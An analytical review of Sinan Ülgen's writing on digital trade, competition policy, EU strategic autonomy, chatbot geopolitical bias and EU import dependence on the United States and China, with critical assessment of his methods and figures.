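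The plan was flawed because India and Brazil, two of the largest developing countries, were not taking part in the TiSA talks and so could not have reciprocated there. The talks never produced an agreement. At the WTO, India and South Africa have resisted a permanent ban because it would close off a possible source of revenue. In 2024, WTO members renewed the promise only until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

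In June 2016 Ülgen called the WTO "the most appropriate venue" for global rules on taxing e-commerce. That makes sense for customs duties but is puzzling for taxes on profits, which the WTO does not normally handle and for which he had endorsed the OECD's plan five months earlier. The WTO has also weakened since then. The United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can now in effect ignore the ruling. By 2022 Ülgen and Inan described the OECD as the dominant forum for international tax, while noting that many developing countries would prefer the United Nations.

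### Competition policy

The 2016 report has no chapter on competition law, which restrains companies with too much market power. Ülgen took up the subject in 2022, again with Inan. They warned that the large platforms' hoarding of data could create "permanent oligopolistic markets", in which a few companies stay dominant. They reasoned that companies improve their products by processing data, so whoever starts with the most data tends to stay ahead. They considered a new interpretation of competition rules a key part of the answer.

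They cited action by several governments. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and €1.5 billion in 2019 for abusive practices in online advertising. Turkey fined the company $25 million in 2021, and Mexico opened an investigation into digital advertising. Many governments in developing countries believed that the technology giants were crushing local firms before they could establish themselves.

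The United States was moving the same way. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended measures that could have broken up the largest companies, and the Justice Department sued Google. In July 2021 President Biden signed an order with 72 initiatives on competition. For a short time, American and European officials had similar worries about the same companies. Ülgen had looked for this kind of convergence in 2016, but he had left out competition policy.

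The chapter on the EU, which Ülgen wrote with his Carnegie colleague Richard Youngs, is more sceptical of Brussels. They describe a union whose trade and technology policies had become more competitive than cooperative, partly because other powers had hardened their own. They point out that since 2018 several member states had wanted looser competition rules so that European "champions" could grow. A government that asks for this while fining Google invites the suspicion that it cares more about which companies dominate a market than about preventing dominance.

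American critics direct that suspicion at the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. It bans them from ranking their own services above competitors', the conduct for which Google was fined in 2017. Burwell and Propp give evidence for both sides. Andreas Schwab, a member of the European Parliament, said openly that he wanted to counter the dominance of American firms, while other Europeans saw the EU's digital laws as a better model for everyone. The laws were bound to affect American companies most, because they supplied most of the services.

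Trump has treated the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes as a single grievance. In August 2025 he threatened additional tariffs on countries that have any of them, and said they were all "designed to harm, or discriminate against American Technology". The Commission, France and Germany replied that the threat violated Europe's sovereignty. That November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked a possible agreement on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital rules, which would leave European steelmakers facing tariffs because of a dispute about search engines and social networks.

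## Does he still argue for a joint approach now that AI and economic security lead the agenda?

Ülgen still argues for a joint approach, but only in part. In November 2024 he wanted the EU and the United States to cooperate more closely on technology, but by June 2026 he was describing the United States as a risk to the EU's supplies. In 2016 he asked who should write the rules of the internet, while his later work is mostly about economic security, or how the EU can withstand pressure applied through trade and technology.

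### A competitor in 2022

Ülgen and Youngs presented the United States mainly as a competitor in their EU chapter for the 2022 volume by Ülgen and colleagues. They divided the EU's digital policy into efforts to restrain the American technology giants and efforts to make Europe more self-reliant. The latter included a goal, set in 2020, of attracting more than €20 billion of investment in AI each year. The Commission also wanted companies to develop AI with European data.

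Youngs and Ülgen described this policy but did not recommend it. They thought the EU had become preoccupied with its own vulnerability and less generous in its trade with poorer countries. They doubted that it had a coherent long-term vision, but they did not turn to the United States for one.

Ülgen's own plan for the volume had also moved away from leadership by two powers. He gathered views from the United States, the EU, China, Russia, India, Africa and Latin America, and looked for reforms with enough support across these countries and regions. He proposed a high-level task force to bring the work together. He and Inan argued that global rules had so far favoured rich countries and that developing countries too often had to accept rules they had little part in writing. India had made a similar complaint about the system Ülgen defended in 2016.

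### An ally to catch up with in 2024

"Open strategic autonomy" is the EU's term for being able to act alone while keeping its trade open. In *EU Open Strategic Autonomy and the Future of the Global Economic Order* (2024), Eugenia Baroncelli, a political scientist at the University of Bologna, and Ülgen asked whether nine EU measures made the union more independent of the United States.

They counted a measure as a step towards autonomy if it hurt American interests, drew open American criticism or led Washington to adapt. They counted the EU as a follower if it responded to an American scheme with a complementary one.

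| EU measure | What it does | Baroncelli and Ülgen's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism | Puts a charge on carbon-intensive imports | More autonomy |
| Critical Raw Materials Act | Sets supply targets for 17 materials | A reaction to US subsidies |
| European Chips Act | Aims to mobilise €43 billion for chips | Still a follower |
| Net-Zero Industry Act | Aims to make 40 percent of the clean technology the EU needs by 2030 | A reaction to US subsidies |
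| Investment screening | Coordinates national checks on foreign investors | Closer to the US |
| Export controls | Restrict sales of goods with military uses | Closer to the US |
| Single Market Emergency Instrument | Lets the Commission ask firms for supply data in a crisis | More autonomy, but a catch-up measure |
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Checks foreign subsidies to firms active in the EU | More autonomy in one passage, closer to the US in another |
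| Anti-Coercion Instrument | Allows countermeasures against economic pressure | More autonomy |

Their overall verdict is unclear. They write that the measures are leading the EU towards more autonomy from the United States, but also that most of them are attempts to catch up that bring the two closer. Both can be true if autonomy means having the same tools as Washington, since the EU can then use its own export controls sometimes alongside the United States and sometimes against its wishes.

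The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument covers cases in which a country threatens trade measures to make the EU change one of its laws. Baroncelli and Ülgen hoped that Brussels and Washington would use such powers together against China and Russia, but Trump's later tariff threats over EU digital rules closely fit the instrument's definition of coercion.

They still expected "general agreement with the United States on broad objectives", with occasional friction. They wanted the two sides to coordinate their investment and seek new WTO rules together, including an exemption for subsidies that serve shared aims such as fighting climate change. They also wanted cooperation to go beyond the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the forum the two sides set up in 2021.

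### What the TTC could and could not do

The TTC came closest to the joint leadership Ülgen had called for in 2016. It gave officials a regular place to work on technical standards, and in December 2022 it produced a joint road map on trustworthy AI. Its last ministerial meeting before Trump's return to office was in April 2024.

The best argument for such a forum in Baroncelli and Ülgen's chapter is that Europe and the United States have more bargaining power with China if they act together. Both depend heavily on China for critical raw materials, while China depends on them for the design and manufacture of advanced chips. They can also avoid paying for the same factories twice. The chapter cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the EU would need about $164 billion of investment to reach its goal of a fifth of the world chip market by 2030. That is about three and a half times what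 the Chips Act is meant to mobilise.

But the TTC could not stop its members from legislating against each other. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which tied subsidies for electric cars and batteries to local content. Before the TTC met that December, Lichfield and Riekeles wrote in *How the EU and the US should overcome their trade and supply chain disputes* that new trade disagreements were becoming the main focus, possibly at the expense of joint projects. Officials could discuss the act, but only Congress could change it. This happened under President Biden, who wanted good relations with the EU, so Trump's return cannot explain all of the TTC's weakness.

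Baroncelli and Ülgen's chapter came out on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory, in *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* (Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues, 2024). Ülgen edited the volume with Rosa Balfour, the director of Carnegie Europe. In their introduction, they questioned whether "sovereignty" was the right word, given how far the EU fell short of its ambitions in technology and defence.

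Nine days later, Balfour and Ülgen (2024) wrote about Trump directly in *Europe's Fledgling Economic Statecraft and the Trump Challenge*. They called America's focus on its own greatness, even at its allies' expense, the most substantive shock to the rules-based order. Trump had just threatened Canada and Mexico with tariffs over drugs and migration, and Balfour and Ülgen expected Washington to press the EU to align with it on China. They still called the United States the EU's main ally, but they addressed their advice to the EU alone, saying it should grow faster and strengthen its economic security without neglecting the needs of its partners in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

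### How five AI models described the world

Ülgen's main paper on AI does not propose joint rules like those he used to recommend, though AI would seem an obvious subject for them. In *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) examined how chatbots present international politics. He worried that people who once compared many sources would now read a single confident answer and not notice its bias.

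He put ten prompts to five models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 from the United States, Mistral 7B from France, and Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao from China. Nine prompts were statements to agree or disagree with, and one was a question. He asked the models to take a firm position to avoid evasive answers. The table gives the answers to five of the prompts, with Qwen's answers in English.

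| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's concerns over NATO enlargement are valid | Yes | Yes | To some extent | Not entirely | Yes |
| NATO's intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law | Not fully | No | Yes | Not fully | No |
| Exports of advanced AI chips to China should be curtailed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not across the board | No |
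| The US should go to war with China if necessary to protect Taiwan | No | No | Yes | As a last resort | No |
| Promoting democracy abroad should be a foreign policy objective | It depends | Yes | Yes | It depends | No |

Ülgen concluded that each model has a worldview. He found ChatGPT's answers balanced and broadly liberal, and Llama's centred on the United States. Llama's answers cited American values to justify promoting democracy, although the prompt did not mention America. He saw a European preference for international rules in Mistral's answers and official Chinese thinking in Doubao's.

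The label fits Doubao well and the other models loosely. Neither American model gave answers that supported a war over Taiwan or fully accepted the legality of NATO's intervention in Kosovo. Mistral's answers were more hawkish on both issues. All five models gave answers in favor of treating democracy and human rights as universal values, though Doubao's added that each country should find its own way to them.

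The most interesting result came when Ülgen asked Qwen the same questions in Chinese. Its answers now described Russia's concerns as "reasonable", argued against limits on chip exports and firmly opposed an American war over Taiwan. Ülgen thought Qwen was probably drawing on different bodies of text in the two languages. That is plausible, but later training or Chinese content rules could have the same effect, and his test cannot distinguish between these causes.

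The test is too small to establish a national pattern. Its only European model, Mistral 7B, has about seven billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), while the Llama version has 70 billion, so some of the differences may come from size. Requiring the models to take a firm position may also have exaggerated the differences. Ülgen reports one set of answers and recommends that others test how consistent such answers are, including at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. Newer models have replaced those he used, so his results are poor evidence of what a chatbot would answer today. His method is still useful because anyone can put the same question to a current model in two languages.

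He recommended more openness about training data, public education about the models' biases and tools for comparing models side by side. He warned that democratic and illiberal governments might use the models to compete for public opinion. He addressed governments, companies and researchers in general, whereas in 2016 he would probably have followed such a warning with a proposal for joint American and European action.

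### Explaining the quarrel over regulation

In April 2025 he spoke more directly about the EU and the United States in *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Order*, a Carnegie podcast with Momtaz and Winter-Levy. They discussed the Paris AI summit, where the French president and the American vice-president had taken different positions. Ülgen agreed that there was real tension, and said it was about regulating technology in general. EU laws pursue several public goals at once and so cost companies more. The EU also worries more about monopolies, partly because most of the companies are American.

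The host, Rym Momtaz, asked why Europe needed sovereignty over AI if the United States was on its side. Ülgen replied that it had become clear some technologies "can be weaponized", and that AI is closely tied to hard power. He also mentioned the revenue that goes to whoever owns the big AI companies. He did not propose a way to settle the quarrel, and his practical advice was for individuals, who could compare two models or learn to write better prompts.

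Sam Winter-Levy, the other guest, gave the most concrete example of American leverage. American companies design essentially all of the most advanced AI chips, and in its last weeks the Biden administration issued a plan to regulate access to the chips almost everywhere, including in Europe. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the plan, but the plan still supports Ülgen's answer on sovereignty, because even a friendly administration had claimed the power to decide how many chips its allies could buy.

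Ülgen returned to Europe's technology ambitions in June 2025, in a Carnegie exchange titled *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* He asked the questions, and Raluca Csernatoni, a Carnegie colleague who works on technology, answered them. In her view, national interests are holding back the EU's digital autonomy.

### A source of risk in 2026

Ülgen's fullest recent work, *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage* (2026), is about imports. It uses trade data to find where other countries could put pressure on the EU. Ülgen gives each product two scores between 0 and 1. Import vulnerability is high if the EU buys from few countries, over long distances or in unstable amounts. Substitution difficulty is high if the EU is weak at making the product and few other countries export it. Each score is the simple average of its components.

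He then compared 2019 with 2024. An "emerging-risk" product was easy to replace in 2019 and hard to replace by 2024, although the EU's imports of it still looked safe. Suppose twenty countries were strong exporters of a certain electric motor in 2019 but only five were in 2024. If the EU still buys steadily from several of them, its supply looks safe, but it would have few alternatives if one stopped selling.

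Of the 5,238 products the EU imported in 2024, 267 fell into this group. They were worth about $341 billion, or 12.2 percent of imports, and included network equipment, electric motors and data-processing machines. Products that had become both vulnerable and hard to replace since 2019 were worth about $128 billion. Lithium-ion batteries made up over a third of that.

Ülgen considers the emerging risks more dangerous than the obvious ones because governments are already working on the latter. Acting before suppliers gain leverage makes sense, but "more dangerous" is too strong, since a sudden loss of Chinese batteries would do harm now. The comparison also uses only two years, one before a pandemic and one after, and it treats a product that barely crossed the line between easy and hard the same as one that moved a long way.

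#### The United States and China

In 2024, China supplied 25 percent of the hard-to-replace goods that the EU imported from outside the bloc, and the United States supplied 9.6 percent. Ülgen also gives lower shares of 15.6 and 6.2 percent, apparently because the total there includes trade between EU members. Elsewhere he writes that five countries account for 16 percent of critical imports, which is impossible if China alone supplies 25 percent. The 16 percent probably refers to his score for a country's importance to supply chains, not to the value of its goods.

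He compared countries' votes in the UN General Assembly from 2020 to 2025 with the EU's to judge who might use such power. The United States was in the "strategic core" of important and politically close suppliers, along with Norway and the United Kingdom. China, India and Brazil were in the "zone of dependence" of important but politically distant suppliers.

Yet he concludes that the United States is the EU's "most paradoxical partner" and is becoming one of the largest multipliers of risk in its supply chains. This is Ülgen's own reading of American trade and foreign policy, and a reasonable one, but it does not follow from the votes, most of which took place before Trump's second term. The study measures Europe's imports, so it does not capture the harm that tariffs, Trump's favourite threat, do to its exports. It does show that the United States has leverage through energy, because the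 EU has come to rely more on American oil and liquefied gas since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ülgen describes a "double bind" in which Europe depends on the United States for energy and on China for technology.

He recommends "selective de-risking" and describes strategic autonomy as "neither decoupling nor alignment". He thinks the EU should leave most trade alone, since he rates 81 percent of its imports as low risk, and concentrate on the few goods whose loss would have effects throughout the economy. It could stockpile them, find other suppliers or support production at home. He welcomes the trade agreement that the EU concluded with India in January 2026, and urges the EU to modernise its customs union with Turkey, which he helped to negotiate in the 1990s. He suggests producing the most exposed products jointly with allies, but proposes no special programme with the United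 States.

#### Goods only

The study covers goods but not digital services. Ülgen concedes in an endnote that a full measure of economic coercion should ideally include control over infrastructure and intellectual property. The omission affects his main finding, because Europe appears to depend on China for technology if one counts batteries, computers and solar cells, but American companies hold most of its cloud market. The European Commission's 2022 study of dependencies had included software and cybersecurity.

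If Ülgen had counted services, the United States would have looked like a much larger source of technological dependence. That would support his warning about American unpredictability. It would also give the EU a reason to keep negotiating with Washington over digital rules, because the EU cannot replace American cloud providers quickly and will need some agreement on how they operate in the meantime.
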